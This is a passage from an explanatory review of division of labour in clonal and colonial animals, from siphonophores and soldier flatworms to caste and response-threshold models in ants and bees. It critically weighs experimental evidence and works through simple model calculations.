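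Comparing species is harder because the number of times a method detects a gene depends partly on the gene's length and on how complete the species' reference sequences are. Munro and colleagues therefore compared ratios between zooid types within each species. For example, a gene might score 100 in the palpons of one species and 50 in its feeding zooids, but 20 and 10 in another species where the method detects only a fifth as much. The raw scores differ fivefold between the species, but the ratio is 2 in both.

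Samples from the four best-studied species grouped by species when the researchers compared raw gene activity scores, but by zooid type when they used ratios. Out of 3,174 genes, the number whose activity depended mainly on species fell from 2,125 to 494 with ratios, and the number that depended mainly on zooid type rose from 168 to 349. Most genes then fit neither description. Still, palpons from different species resemble each other in the genes they use, as expected if the zooid types are older than the species.

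None of these studies measured how much the colony benefits from specialization. The man-of-war's tentacle zooid is evidently built to catch prey, and in *Nanomia* the small swimming zooids near the front steer while the larger, older ones provide most of the thrust. To show a benefit, a researcher would have to compare such a colony with one of the same size made of all-purpose zooids, and no siphonophore is built that way. The disadvantages are just as hard to measure. Every swimming zooid or bract needs food that it cannot catch, and a colony that lost its feeding zooids would starve.

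### Moss animals

Siphonophores are unusual, since in most colonial animals all the zooids have the same structure and do the same work, as Siebert and colleagues point out. Colonial sea squirts, for example, are clones with no specialized zooids. Genetic identity is therefore not enough to produce specialists, which is consistent with the theory on relatedness.

Moss animals, or bryozoans, cover almost the whole range between these extremes. Their colonies grow as crusts or small bushes on rocks, shells and seaweed, and an ordinary zooid is less than a millimeter long and feeds with a ring of tentacles. In some species every zooid is like this, but others also have zooids called avicularia, with a snapping jaw that evolved from the lid that closes an ordinary zooid. Vibracula have a long bristle in place of the lid and sweep it over the colony's surface. Other zooids are little more than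 struts or anchors. These specialized zooids don't feed, so they live on food that passes from their neighbors through pores in the walls.

A jaw that snaps at small crawling animals suggests defense, and a sweeping bristle suggests cleaning, but these functions are inferred from form. Specialized zooids may also have other functions. In *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites*, Whyte (2021) mentions moss animals as a case in which specialists transfer nutrients.

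The drawback is clearer, since each specialist takes up material and space that could have gone to a zooid that feeds and reproduces. For this reason, the paleontologist Thomas Schopf argued in 1973 that a colony needs stable conditions to support members that do neither. He predicted that polymorphic species (those with more than one kind of zooid) would be more common in stable seas.

Carl Simpson, Jeremy Jackson and Amalia Herrera-Cubilla tested the prediction in 2017 with moss animals from the two coasts of Panama. Conditions vary much more on the Pacific side than on the Caribbean side. Specialized zooids were about equally common among the species of both coasts, which counts against Schopf's explanation. However, the two coasts shared a single fauna until the land bridge rose a few million years ago, and a lineage that already had specialists could have kept them after conditions changed.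 The result is therefore better evidence about where specialists persist than about where they first evolve.

### Soldier aphids

Unlike physically joined zooids, aphids can easily leave or take food for themselves, because each is a separate insect with its own mouthparts. Female aphids reproduce without mating for much of the year, so the aphids on one plant may all be copies of one founder. In a minority of species, some of the young become soldiers.

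Siddiqui, Zou and colleagues (2019) studied *Pseudoregma bambucicola*, an aphid that feeds on bamboo in southern China, in *Functional Morphology and Defensive Behavior in a Social Aphid*. Its soldiers are sterile and stay in the first stage of growth for life, while their sisters molt and become adults that reproduce. The study measured 101 soldiers, 183 ordinary first-stage young and 186 adults from 62 colonies. Soldiers were about as long and wide as ordinary first-stage young, but had longer head horns and longer front and hind legs for their size.

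In the field, soldiers tried to drive their horns into predators. Larger predators often drew larger groups of soldiers, which usually attacked the legs, as if to topple the animal off the stem. The soldiers also waved their long hind legs, which Siddiqui and colleagues interpret as a bluff to scare enemies away. Earlier researchers had seen soldiers crush the eggs of hoverflies, whose larvae eat aphids. A soldier can also lift a newly hatched hoverfly larva and drop off the plant with it.

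These observations show that the soldiers fight and how their horns and legs help them do it. They don't show how many aphids the soldiers save, because the researchers did not compare colonies with soldiers to similar colonies without them. The researchers also did not test whether each group of aphids on a stem was one clone. In 1990 the zoologist William Foster published experimental evidence that soldiers of another species, *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, which lives inside hollow growths on poplar trees, defend their colonies effectively against natural predators.

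Siddiqui and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which soldiers put their growth into weapons rather than body size. Their measurements are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because soldiers and ordinary young overlapped in length and width. The mother probably loses more, since she produces a sterile daughter in place of a fertile one. The researchers rely on earlier studies for this point. Soldier numbers rise in autumn, fall in summer and are higher in larger populations. One would expect this pattern if producing soldiers reduces reproduction and the danger varies, but large populations also attract more enemies and fewer protective ants.

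### Soldiers and breeders from one wasp egg

*Copidosoma floridanum* is a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in moth eggs. One wasp egg divides into a ball of cells, which multiplies into more than 2,000 embryos inside the growing caterpillar. Most become ordinary larvae, which eat the caterpillar and emerge as adult wasps. About 100 to 200 develop early into slender soldiers that patrol the caterpillar and die without becoming adults. The ordinary larvae and soldiers all come from one egg, fertilized or unfertilized, so they are clones of a single sex.

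Whyte explains that soldiers, unlike breeders, come from embryos that receive no germ cells. The clone divides germ from soma as an animal body does, except that its soma consists of separate larvae. Because they lack germ cells, these soldiers are certain to be sterile, whereas the sterility of soldiers in many flatworms is uncertain.

Uka, Takahashi-Nakaguchi and colleagues (2013), in *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp*, tested whether the soldiers fight. It was unclear whether males do, because male soldiers in the American strain have the same slender form as females but attack nothing. The researchers put one soldier and one larva of a rival wasp species in a drop of fluid and watched them for six hours. They counted it as an attack if the soldier held the larva in its jaws for more than a minute. Across four rival species, 70 of 88 female soldiers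 and 58 of 154 males attacked. The victims shrank and died within minutes.

The contrast between the two strains shows the risk of judging function from form, since an observer who saw only the shape of an American male soldier would take it for a fighter.

Uka and colleagues also let both species develop in the same caterpillar. They exposed moth eggs to *C. floridanum*, then let the rival lay its eggs in the caterpillars after their first molt. The table gives the percentage of caterpillars from which each species emerged. Each experiment used 100 caterpillars, or 50 where the rival was *Meteorus pulchricornis*.

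| Rival species | Male brood: *C. floridanum* / rival | Female brood: *C. floridanum* / rival | Rival on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glyptapanteles pallipes* | 68 / 20 | 78 / 12 | 80 |
| *Cotesia ruficrus* | 80 / 6 | 76 / 4 | 74 |
| *Meteorus pulchricornis* | 34 / 0 | 36 / 2 | 56 |

On its own, *C. floridanum* emerged from 86 to 88 percent of caterpillars. It nearly always beat its rivals, but its brood did not always survive. Against *Meteorus*, most of the caterpillars died and neither species emerged.

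The soldiers' part in these victories is uncertain. *C. floridanum* also had a head start inside the caterpillar and many more larvae, and the experiment had no broods without soldiers to separate the soldiers' effect from these advantages. Male and female broods did not differ significantly, even though male soldiers attack about half as often. Perhaps a few attackers are enough, or perhaps the other advantages matter more. An experiment with the American strain, whose males don't fight, might help distinguish these explanations.

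Uka and colleagues didn't measure the resources that go into soldiers either. In a brood with 100 soldiers and 2,000 breeders, about 5 percent of the embryos have become soldiers, but soldiers are small and develop early, so their share of the food may be less. In an experiment published in 2000, a polyembryonic wasp (one whose eggs each divide into many embryos) changed its proportion of soldiers when a competitor was present. Female soldiers also kill male embryos in the same caterpillar, but those males come from another egg and so belong to a different clone.

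### Flatworm soldiers inside snails

Trematodes are parasitic flatworms that usually pass through a snail before infecting a second kind of animal. A larva enters the snail and multiplies asexually, producing a colony of genetically identical worms. In many species these worms are rediae, small sacs with a mouth and gut. The rediae produce the swimming larvae that leave the snail to find the next host. A colony's success depends on how many of these larvae it releases over its life.

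Biologists first described soldiers in colonies of trematode flatworms in 2010 and 2011. In *Evolution, phylogenetic distribution and functional ecology of division of labour in trematodes*, Poulin, Kamiya and Lagrue (2019) list 15 species, from three families, with evidence of soldiers. Large rediae produce the swimming larvae and hardly move. The soldiers are small, active rediae with relatively large mouthparts, which attach to competing parasites and kill them within minutes or hours. Because the three families are not each other's closest relatives, Poulin and colleagues tentatively suggest that soldiers evolved three times.

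Some specialists doubt that these are castes. Young rediae are small and mobile, and Galaktionov and colleagues argued in 2015 that the supposed soldiers in *Himasthla elongata* are juveniles that will later reproduce. Each worm would then fight when young and breed when old, which is still a division of labor but not lifelong specialization. Both accounts predict small fighters and large breeders, so the worms' size and shape cannot show which is correct.

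Poulin and colleagues tested whether soldiers can become breeders in *Philophthalmus*, a parasite of New Zealand mud snails. Its soldiers are about a tenth the size of its breeders. Soldiers kept in a dish without breeders for 50 days grew only modestly, and few showed signs of the tissue that produces swimming larvae. Breeders are more flexible. In dishes with fewer soldiers, they spent more time attacking competitors, and those that spent more time fighting produced fewer young. A colony can therefore make up for a shortage of soldiers for a while, but not for a shortage of breeders.

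### What soldiers are worth to a flatworm colony

*Philophthalmus* often shares its snail with another trematode, *Maritrema*, which infects almost half the snails in some places. Sharing a snail cuts the long-term output of a *Philophthalmus* colony by about half, so an effective defense could greatly benefit the colony.

Poulin's group assembled worms from snails into small colonies in dishes, with chosen numbers of soldiers and breeders. Worms from one snail went into every treatment, so genetic differences did not affect the comparison. With *Maritrema* present, colonies with more soldiers had larger breeders and released more swimming larvae in total. Without *Maritrema*, the extra soldiers did not clearly help or harm the colonies.

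This is a direct measurement of benefit in offspring, and a clearer one than we have for any other animal in this section. But the researchers added soldiers to a fixed number of breeders, so the colonies with more soldiers also had more worms. The result shows that soldiers are useful when there is an enemy, but not whether a colony does better with soldiers than with the same mass of all-purpose worms, which is the comparison needed to test the theory of specialization. A dish also can't reproduce the main disadvantage of soldiers inside a snail, where food and space are limited and soldiers may take the place of breeders.

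Poulin and colleagues express a colony's success as

*R*₀ = *T* × *D*,

where *T* is the number of larvae transmitted per unit of time and *D* is how long the infection lasts. The formula shows why soldiers can be worth having even if they reduce output. Suppose a colony without soldiers releases 10 larvae a day for 300 days, or 3,000 in all, and a competitor would halve that. If maintaining soldiers costs a tenth of the output but keeps every competitor out, the colony always releases 2,700. The colony without soldiers averages 3,000 − 1,500*p*, where *p* is its chance of meeting a competitor, so soldiers pay when *p* is above 0.2. If they cost only a fiftieth, they pay when *p* is above 0.04. Cheap soldiers are worth keeping as insurance, and expensive ones are worth it only where invasion is common.

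Real colonies adjust their proportion of soldiers in the expected direction. After a year in the laboratory, *Philophthalmus* colonies that shared their snail with *Maritrema* had a much higher proportion of soldiers than colonies that had the snail to themselves. Experimentally infecting snails with *Maritrema* produced the same shift, so the competitor causes it. In shared snails, *Maritrema* colonies were smaller where soldiers were more numerous, which fits effective defense, although a weak *Maritrema* colony could also leave more room for soldiers. In places where competitors are rare, *Philophthalmus* colonies have a lower proportion of soldiers.

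Colonies don't raise their proportion of soldiers in response to every threat. Starving the snail for ten weeks had no significant effect on the proportion. Drilling a hole in the snail's shell, which could let in microbes, raised the proportion about as much as a competitor did, but nobody has shown that soldiers can kill microbes. A second *Philophthalmus* colony in the same snail left the proportion unchanged, even though the two colonies limited each other's numbers. Soldiers may be unable to recognize members of another colony of their own species, or unable to defeat them.

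All 15 species that Poulin and colleagues listed live in marine snails, though Poulin's team suspected that this partly reflected where people had looked. *The physical soldier caste of an invasive, human-infecting flatworm is morphologically extreme and obligately sterile* (Metz and Hechinger, 2024) describes soldiers in *Haplorchis pumilio*, which lives in a freshwater snail and can infect people who eat raw fish. Its soldiers have a muscular throat five times as large as that of young or mature breeders. They also lack the tissue that produces offspring and grow along a different path from young breeders, so in this species soldiers are not merely juveniles.

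In dishes, the soldiers attacked other trematode species, while young and mature breeders never attacked. The soldiers left worms from other *H. pumilio* colonies alone, so, like those of *Philophthalmus*, they seem to have no defense against rivals of their own species. Metz and Hechinger also surveyed infected snails in southern California, where the species is an invader, and calculated that it caused about 94 percent of trematode deaths from competition there. They estimated that figure from the pattern of infections, and it measures damage to rivals, not the colony's own output. Still, it supports defense as the explanation for these soldiers much more strongly than their shape alone does.

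## Castes and task roles in ants and bees

In ant and bee colonies, diet and hormones turn a larva into a queen, a worker or, in some ants, a soldier, and the adult keeps that body for life. Workers with the same body then divide jobs such as nursing and foraging, because some respond sooner than others to the colony's needs.

### Diet, hormones and body form

A fertilized honeybee egg can become a queen or a worker. Nurse bees feed every young larva jelly from glands in their heads. After about three days, they switch most larvae to a poorer mixture that includes honey and pollen, but keep feeding royal jelly to a few larvae in larger cells. These become queens, with well over a hundred egg tubes in each ovary, while a worker has a dozen or fewer. Beekeepers raise queens by moving young larvae from worker cells into queen-sized ones. The larvae in a hive are sisters, not clones, but moving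 a larva doesn't change its genes, so the food must account for the difference.

Food acts partly through hormones. *A chromatin link to caste identity in the carpenter ant* lists insulin and other hormone signals, along with DNA methylation, among the mechanisms linked to honeybee castes. Insulin signaling helps animals match growth to food supply, and juvenile hormone controls how insect larvae mature. According to *Epigenetic Mechanisms Governing Behavioral Reprogramming In The Ant Camponotus Floridanus*, caste in some ants depends on both the larva's genome and outside signals, such as juvenile hormone from the nurses.

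Experiments on *Pheidole* ants, which have big-headed soldiers as well as small workers, give direct evidence that juvenile hormone influences caste. In the 1980s, Diana Wheeler and Frederik Nijhout treated larvae with a chemical that mimics the hormone, and larvae that would have become small workers grew into soldiers. They also found that a surplus of adult soldiers suppresses the development of new ones, much as a heterocyst keeps its neighbors from becoming heterocysts. This lets the colony keep its proportion of soldiers fairly steady. In 2012, Rajendhran Rajakumar and colleagues used the same kind of treatment to produce extra-large "supersoldiers" in *Pheidole* species that normally have none.

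Masaki Kamakura reported in 2011 that a single protein in royal jelly, which he called royalactin, makes honeybee larvae develop into queens. But in 2016, Anja Buttstedt and colleagues reported that larvae could become queens on food without it.

### Chemical marks and caste

The larva's cells need some way to store the effect of a few days' feeding. DNA methylation is an obvious candidate because cells copy methyl tags when they divide. In *Nutritional Control of Reproductive Status in Honeybees via DNA Methylation*, Kucharski, Maleszka and colleagues (2008) tested this idea by treating newly hatched larvae with short pieces of RNA that reduce the activity of the gene for Dnmt3, an enzyme that adds new methyl tags. About 80 percent of the treated larvae became queens with fully developed ovaries, while about 80 percent of the control larvae became sterile workers, according to Lab Online's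 *ComBio*.

The experiment is good evidence that Dnmt3 affects which way a larva develops. Kucharski and colleagues interpreted it more broadly, as a sign that bees use methylation to store information about their diet. That would require the diet to change the tags on particular genes, and those tags to change what the genes do. *RNA interference knockdown of DNA methyltransferase 3 affects gene alternative splicing* (2013) describes one way the tags might change what genes do, which is by affecting splicing, the step in which a cell cuts up a gene's message and joins selected pieces. Queens and workers differ in brain methylation, and these differences correlate with differences in splicing.

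Other researchers have since questioned whether queens and workers reliably differ in methylation. In 2012, Brian Herb and colleagues found no such differences, but they did find differences between nurses and foragers, many of which reversed when foragers went back to nursing. In *Robust DNA Methylation in the Clonal Raider Ant Brain* (2016), Romain Libbrecht and colleagues compared raider ants in the egg-laying and brood-care phases of their colony cycle and found no difference in methylation. Many methylation tags appeared in only one sample, and this variation produced apparent differences between phases when they applied the statistical methods of earlier studies to their own data. They concluded that no good evidence linked genome-wide methylation to caste in any social insect.

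In a more direct test published in 2023, Iryna Ivasyk and colleagues disabled the gene for Dnmt1, the enzyme that copies existing methyl tags, in clonal raider ants. The mutants had far less methylation than normal ants, yet they developed normally, and the researchers found no sign that methylation controls caste. The mutants were sterile, so the enzyme matters for making eggs. This doesn't refute the honeybee result, since the species and the enzymes differ and raider ants have no ordinary queens, but it makes methylation an unlikely general explanation for insect castes.

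The evidence is better for marks on histones. One such mark, the acetyl tag, generally makes nearby genes easier to read. Florida carpenter ants (*Camponotus floridanus*) have small workers called minors, which do most of the foraging, and large ones called majors, which defend the nest and rarely forage. In *Epigenetic (re)programming of caste-specific behavior in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, Simola, Graham and colleagues (2016) injected the brains of young majors with a drug that blocks the enzymes that remove acetyl tags. The majors began to forage and kept doing so. Silencing the gene for one of these enzymes had the same effect.

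The thesis on *Camponotus* reports that timing is critical. Feeding the drug to month-old minors made them forage more, but feeding it to month-old majors did not. Injecting majors with it within a day of becoming adults had a lasting effect on their behavior. In 2020, Karl Glastad and colleagues linked the effect to juvenile hormone. They found that the treatment reduced the activity of genes for enzymes that break down the hormone, and that untreated minors also have low levels of these enzymes and high levels of the hormone.

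These experiments changed the ants' behavior but not their bodies. A treated major still has a major's large head, which formed when it was a larva. So an ant's caste includes at least its build and its readiness to do certain jobs, which are set at different times in development.

### Species in which genes bias caste

In some ants, a larva's genes influence its caste. Some populations of *Pogonomyrmex* harvester ants contain two genetic lineages, and a queen mates with males of both. Daughters of males from her own lineage typically become queens, while daughters of males from the other lineage become workers. In the leafcutter ant *Acromyrmex echinatior*, William Hughes and Jacobus Boomsma found in 2008 that the daughters of some males were more likely than their half-sisters to become queens.

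Genes can also affect caste in raider ants, but the differences arise between clonal lines, not within them. Waring Trible and colleagues (2023) found a mutant strain in which ants that would normally have become workers developed wings and other queen-like traits. These mutants depended on ordinary workers to survive. Ulrich and colleagues note that among normal lines, how large a larva grows depends on the combination of its own genotype and that of the workers raising it. To rule out genetic effects, experimenters therefore have to use larvae and nurses from one line.

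### Response thresholds

Workers with the same build still have to divide the daily work. The best-known explanation is the response-threshold model. Every task has a stimulus, *s*, that measures how much the colony needs it, such as the signals of hungry larvae. Every worker has a threshold for the task, θ, and becomes likely to start when the stimulus is high compared with the threshold. In the usual version, the odds that a worker starts in a given time step are the ratio of stimulus to threshold raised to a power η:

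*P* / (1 − *P*) = (*s*/θ)^η.

Solving for the probability *P* gives

*P* = *s*^η / (*s*^η + θ^η).

When the stimulus equals the threshold, *P* is one-half. The exponent η sets how sharply the response rises around that point. Suppose *s* = 10 and two ants have thresholds of 5 and 20. With η = 2, *P* is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 for the first ant and 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 for the second. With η = 1 the probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.33, and with η = 4 they would be 0.94 and 0.06. Small differences in threshold can thus produce nearly exclusive roles if the response is steep.

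| Stimulus | Chance that the ant with threshold 5 starts | Chance that the ant with threshold 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Work reduces the stimulus. In the version that Ulrich and colleagues use, with ants that are all equally efficient,

*s*(next step) = *s* + δ − α × *m*/*n*,

where δ is the rate at which the need grows, α is the ants' efficiency, and *m* of the colony's *n* ants are doing the task. The stimulus stays level when *m*/*n* = δ/α. If the need grows by 1.3 units per step and the whole colony working together would remove 2, then on average 65 percent of the ants have to be at work. If fewer are, the stimulus rises until more join in.

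An ant that has started a task quits with a fixed probability, τ, in each step. If the stimulus is steady and there is only one task, she spends a share *P*/(*P* + τ) of her time on it. With τ = 0.2, the ants in the example work 80 and 50 percent of the time, which averages out to the required 65 percent. If a second ant with a threshold of 20 replaces the ant with a threshold of 5, the stimulus climbs from 10 to about 15.4, where each ant works 65 percent of the time. The colony does the same amount of work without any ant knowing how many others are working, but the unmet need is larger.

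This is a form of coordination, since the work done by one ant lowers the stimulus for the others. It takes fewer resources than the dedicated signals of cyanobacteria because the larvae's hunger serves as the cue. Ulrich, Burns and colleagues studied larvae as the source of such a cue in raider ants. They measured how workers' behavior and egg development responded in colonies with different sizes and ratios of workers to larvae.

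The model doesn't explain why clones would have different thresholds. Hasegawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers*, tested whether clones' thresholds differ in *Strumigenys membranifera*, an ant whose unmated queens produce clonal daughters. After confirming with genetic markers that nestmates were clones, they offered individual workers sugar solutions of increasing strength, up to 10 percent, and recorded the weakest one each would drink. Every worker had a consistent cutoff, and the cutoffs differed widely between workers in the same colony.

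A month later, the researchers retested the 16 surviving workers of one colony. The threshold had risen in three, fallen in four and stayed the same in nine. Hasegawa and colleagues attribute the differences to experience acting through chemical marks on DNA or histones, but they didn't measure any marks. They didn't control for age either, and seven newly emerged workers all refused even the 10 percent solution, so age probably accounts for some of the variation. The experiment shows that members of one clone can differ in a measurable threshold. It doesn't show that the differences help the colony, despite the paper's title, or that an ant's response to sugar predicts which jobs she does.

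### How experience can create roles

Thresholds may also change as ants work. In a 1998 version of the model by Guy Theraulaz, Eric Bonabeau and Jean-Louis Deneubourg, an ant's threshold for a task falls while she does it and rises while she doesn't. Suppose two ants both start with a threshold of 10, the stimulus stays at 10, and η = 2, so each has an even chance of working in the first round. Suppose also that an ant's threshold falls by 2 in every round she works and rises by 2 in every round she doesn't. If by luck one works in the first three rounds and the other in none of them, their thresholds become 4 and 16, and their chances of working in the fourth round are 0.86 and 0.28.

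Reinforcement is a positive feedback loop, like those that push cells with the same genes into different states. It can therefore produce specialists from ants that start exactly alike, whereas the fixed-threshold model produces them only if the ants differ at the start.

In 2007, Fabien Ravary and colleagues tested the effect of experience on clonal raider ants by arranging for some workers to find prey on every foraging trip and for others of the same age never to find any. The unsuccessful ants gradually foraged less, and a month later they had specialized in caring for the brood, while the successful ants were still foraging. Because the experimenters decided which ants succeeded, inborn differences cannot explain the result. It isn't clear whether practice or the reward of finding food lowered the foragers' thresholds.

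Other processes could amplify small differences. Tokita and Tarnita (2020), in *Social influence and interaction bias can drive emergent behavioural specialization*, extended a threshold model so that individuals influence one another and interact more with some colony members than with others. In their simulations, these two tendencies reinforced differences between individuals until they specialized. Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, suggest that repeating a task could make a worker more sensitive to the stimuli that prompt it, without any learning.

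### Roles in groups of six or more

Any clonal raider ant can do every job in the colony, so researchers can assemble colonies from ants of the same genotype and age and see whether roles still appear. In *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018), Yuko Ulrich, Daniel Kronauer and three colleagues did this with groups of 1 to 16 ants, which they tracked automatically for 45 days. Charuchandra reports 100 colonies in *Image of the Day*.

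Division of labor appeared among clonal ants in groups as small as six. In larger groups, individual ants were more consistent in what they did and differed more from one another. Ulrich's summary of the work, *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (2019), also reports that ants in larger groups lived longer and had more offspring, and that the offspring grew faster.

Ulrich writes that the team first expected to need a model in which ants influence one another socially. The mathematical biologists Christopher Tokita and Corina Tarnita planned to use the fixed-threshold model only as a baseline, but it reproduced the results alone. Its equations suggest why larger groups would have clearer roles. In a colony of one, the share of ants working on a task is either zero or all, so the stimulus swings widely and at times gets high enough that even a reluctant ant responds. In a colony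 of 16, the stimulus changes in smaller steps, so whether an ant responds depends more on her own threshold. According to *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, models with fixed thresholds, with reinforcement and with interactions between individuals all predict more division of labor in larger groups. A match with the fixed-threshold model is therefore weak evidence for that mechanism.

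Larger raider ant colonies also kept conditions more stable. They almost never left their larvae unattended, while small colonies often did. Larger groups can do this without specialization. If every ant spends half her time away from the larvae, independently of the others, a pair leaves them alone 25 percent of the time, six ants 1.6 percent and 16 ants almost never. A pair could also avoid the problem by specializing, with one ant always staying with the larvae. But the experiment found roles only in groups of six or more, where size alone already removes most of the risk.

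In the team's model, too, most of the gain in stability comes from group size and a smaller part from division of labor. In Rockefeller University's account, Kronauer said, "You don't need specialization to see an effect", although specialization strengthens it. The higher survival and reproduction of larger groups therefore cannot be used to measure how much the roles contribute.

### Where thresholds alone fail

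Ulrich and colleagues then tested the threshold model more rigorously by mixing ants that differed in a known way. They set up 120 colonies in four experiments. Two combined the clonal lines A and B, one with A larvae and one with B larvae. The third combined ants about one month old with ants about three months old, and the fourth combined ordinary workers with intercastes, which are larger workers with more egg tubes. Each experiment compared pure colonies of either type with half-and-half mixtures. The colonies had 16 workers, or 8 in the experiment on body size, and a matching number of larvae.

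If the types differ only in their thresholds, the model predicts that all colonies will do the same average amount of work, because the amount that keeps the stimulus steady, δ/α, doesn't depend on thresholds. It also predicts that the two types will behave more differently in a mixed colony than in separate ones, because the type with lower thresholds starts working before the stimulus is high enough to activate the other. Mixed colonies should therefore show more division of labor than pure ones.

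The ants departed from all three. Pure colonies of line B roamed more than pure colonies of line A, and colonies of old ants roamed more than colonies of young ones, although every colony had the same number of larvae per worker. Mixing had a different effect in each kind of experiment:

| Types in the mixed colonies | Effect of mixing on the difference between the types |
|---|---|
| Lines A and B | Smaller than between pure colonies |
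| Young and old | No detectable change |
| Ordinary workers and intercastes | Larger than between pure colonies |

Only the last result matches the simple model. Division of labor was higher in colonies of mixed age or size than in pure colonies, but not consistently higher in colonies that mixed the two clonal lines.

Ulrich and colleagues reproduced all these patterns by letting the types differ in efficiency as well as in threshold. In one of their simulated cases, a colony of the more efficient type working at full strength removes 4.5 units of need per step, and a colony of the less efficient type removes 2. The need for each task grows by 0.6 per step. In colonies of a single type, the efficient ants therefore have to spend 0.6/4.5 = 13 percent of their time on the task, and the inefficient ones 0.6/2 = 30 percent. If the two types are mixed half and half and have about the same thresholds,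 the average efficiency is 3.25 and both spend roughly 0.6/3.25 = 18 percent. They behave alike in the mixed colony because they face the same stimulus, although it can look as if they were copying each other.

A difference in thresholds has the opposite effect. In another simulated case, the type that is 1.5 times as efficient also has a threshold 1.5 times as high. In a mixed colony, the less efficient type responds first and takes on more of the work, so the amounts of work the two types do diverge, as they did for the ordinary workers and intercastes.

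In one of the mixing experiments, lines A and B shared a nest with A larvae, and the A workers changed their behavior more than the B workers. The model produces this pattern if the need is too great for the less efficient type to meet alone. With a need of 1.3 per step for each of two tasks, the less efficient ants would have to spend 65 percent of their time on each, or 130 percent in all. They work at nearly full capacity with or without help, so most of the change in behavior occurs in the more efficient ants.

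The larger model fits better, but it has more adjustable parameters. Ulrich and colleagues chose the parameter values to illustrate the patterns instead of measuring them in ants. They call the added differences candidate mechanisms and say measuring real thresholds, efficiencies and needs is the critical next step. The finding that thresholds alone are not enough to explain the patterns is more secure, because it depends on predictions that hold whatever the thresholds are.

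The comparison between young and old ants is probably the most relevant to clones, since every long-lived colony contains ants of different ages. Division of labor was stronger in colonies that mixed the two ages, so age differences add to whatever differences exist among ants of the same age.

### Defense roles among ants of the same age

Li and colleagues looked for roles in how ants respond to an intruder, a task with a measurable trigger. They divided their same-age ants from one clonal line into 36 colonies of 4 or 8, with larvae, pupae or no brood. They placed a freshly thawed dead worker of another ant species in the nest three times, an hour apart, and recorded how often each raider ant touched it and tried to sting it. Because the intruder was dead, its behavior couldn't provoke one ant more than another.

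Each ant's score was the share of her encounters in which she tried to sting, multiplied by the logarithm of the time she spent stinging. Scores in a single trial ranged from 0, for an ant that touched the intruder 14 times without stinging, to 4.66, for one that stung in 13 of 18 encounters. Restless ants met the intruder more often but were no more likely to attack it in a given encounter, so dividing by the number of encounters lets the score measure readiness to fight and not just activity.

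In groups of eight, the rank correlation of the ants' scores was 0.28 between the first and second trials and 0.46 between the second and third. In groups of four, it was 0.17, which could be chance, and 0.41. These correlations are moderate, too weak to indicate fixed roles, and cover only a few hours. They could have risen because experience reinforced the ants' behavior or because the ants settled down after the first alarm, and the design can't distinguish the two.

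Ants in groups of eight also differed more from each other than ants in groups of four. A larger group could show more variation just because it has more chances to include an extreme individual. To check this, Li and colleagues drew four ants at random from each group of eight, 1,000 times. The simulated groups of four had an average spread between 0.92 and 1.17 in 95 percent of the draws, while the real groups of four averaged 0.82. Living in a larger group therefore seems to increase the differences between ants, at least in this range of group sizes.

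Li and colleagues suggest that the ants differ in thresholds, perhaps because of small chance differences in temperature or food while they were larvae. They write that it is not known how such differences arise among clones raised together.

### Whether specialists do the work better

In *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant* (2008), Anna Dornhaus found that specialist rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) were no more efficient than generalists at any of four tasks: collecting honey, collecting protein, gathering sand grains for the nest wall, and carrying brood to a new nest. Many biologists have assumed that specialized ants become faster with practice, as Adam Smith's workers did. Dornhaus marked more than a thousand ants, whose workers all have the same build, and measured how much work each did per unit of time. When she ranked ants against their nestmates,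 the specialists in sand collecting did worse.

Workers differed in how well they performed, but colonies didn't give jobs to the ants that were best at them. This counts against skill as a general explanation of why worker ants have roles, though roles may have other benefits. Gavin Leighton, Daniel Charbonneau and Dornhaus reported in 2017 that workers of the related species *Temnothorax rugatulus* sometimes took longer to start their next bout of work when it involved a different task. The delay affected both specialists and generalists. As in Goldsby's Avida experiments, specialists would save time by switching less often, even if they did each job no faster.

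Herman and colleagues propose a reason why the workers most ready to do a task might not be the best at it. Under their Weak Worker Hypothesis, a worker has a low threshold for a task because she is especially vulnerable to the problem it relieves. For example, the bees that suffer most from heat should be the first to fan their wings to cool the hive. By protecting themselves they also protect the colony, without needing any special skill.

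To test the idea, they blew hot air into two honeybee hives and collected 42 bees that had started fanning at the entrance and 41 from just inside that had not. A day later they put each bee in its own tube in water at 48°C and timed how long it survived, without knowing which bees had fanned. The fanners died significantly sooner. The researchers call this preliminary because they used only two hives and matched age in only a small subset of the bees. Fanning itself may have weakened the fanners, though collecting them as they started made this less likely.

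The hypothesis's proposers also doubt that it applies to guards and fighters, which need strong bodies, or to bees that remove diseased brood, which may need more resistance to infection. Differences in vulnerability among honeybees may be partly genetic, but in a clone they would have to come from age, development or experience.

Specialization might still help a colony even if its specialists are individually no better at their tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) claimed to find such a benefit in *Division of labour underlies efficient colony defence in a clonal ant*, an earlier preprint of the defense experiment. They measured a colony's efficiency as the total number of times its ants tried to sting the intruder. Colonies whose members differed more in their defense scores made more attempts (*p* = 0.008). This held for both group sizes, with or without brood. They described the link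 between division of labor and efficiency as consistent but correlational.

The 2025 version has a shorter title, and neither its abstract nor its results include the claim. It reports only that larger colonies, and colonies with pupae, stung more. It also casts doubt on the earlier result by showing that the spread of scores in a colony rose steeply with the colony's average score. Some of that rise is arithmetic. If four ants score 0, 0, 1 and 3, and every score then doubles, the spread doubles too, though each ant's share of the fighting stays the same. More aggressive colonies will therefore tend to have both more stings and more variation, without either causing the other.

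Controlling for the average score also weakened the effect of group size on variation, though it remained significant (*p* = 0.03). The experiment is therefore decent evidence that roles exist among near-identical ants, but poor evidence that those roles make defense more effective. Even the total number of stings is only a proxy for successful defense, because the intruder was already dead.

Studies of other species conflict. The preprint lists positive associations between specialization and performance in a nest-building wasp, several other social insects and a cooperatively breeding bird. It also cites an experiment by Evelien Jongepier and Susanne Foitzik (2016) in which increasing specialization in acorn ant colonies made them worse at rescuing their brood during an attack.

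## How shared genes remove conflict, and where it returns

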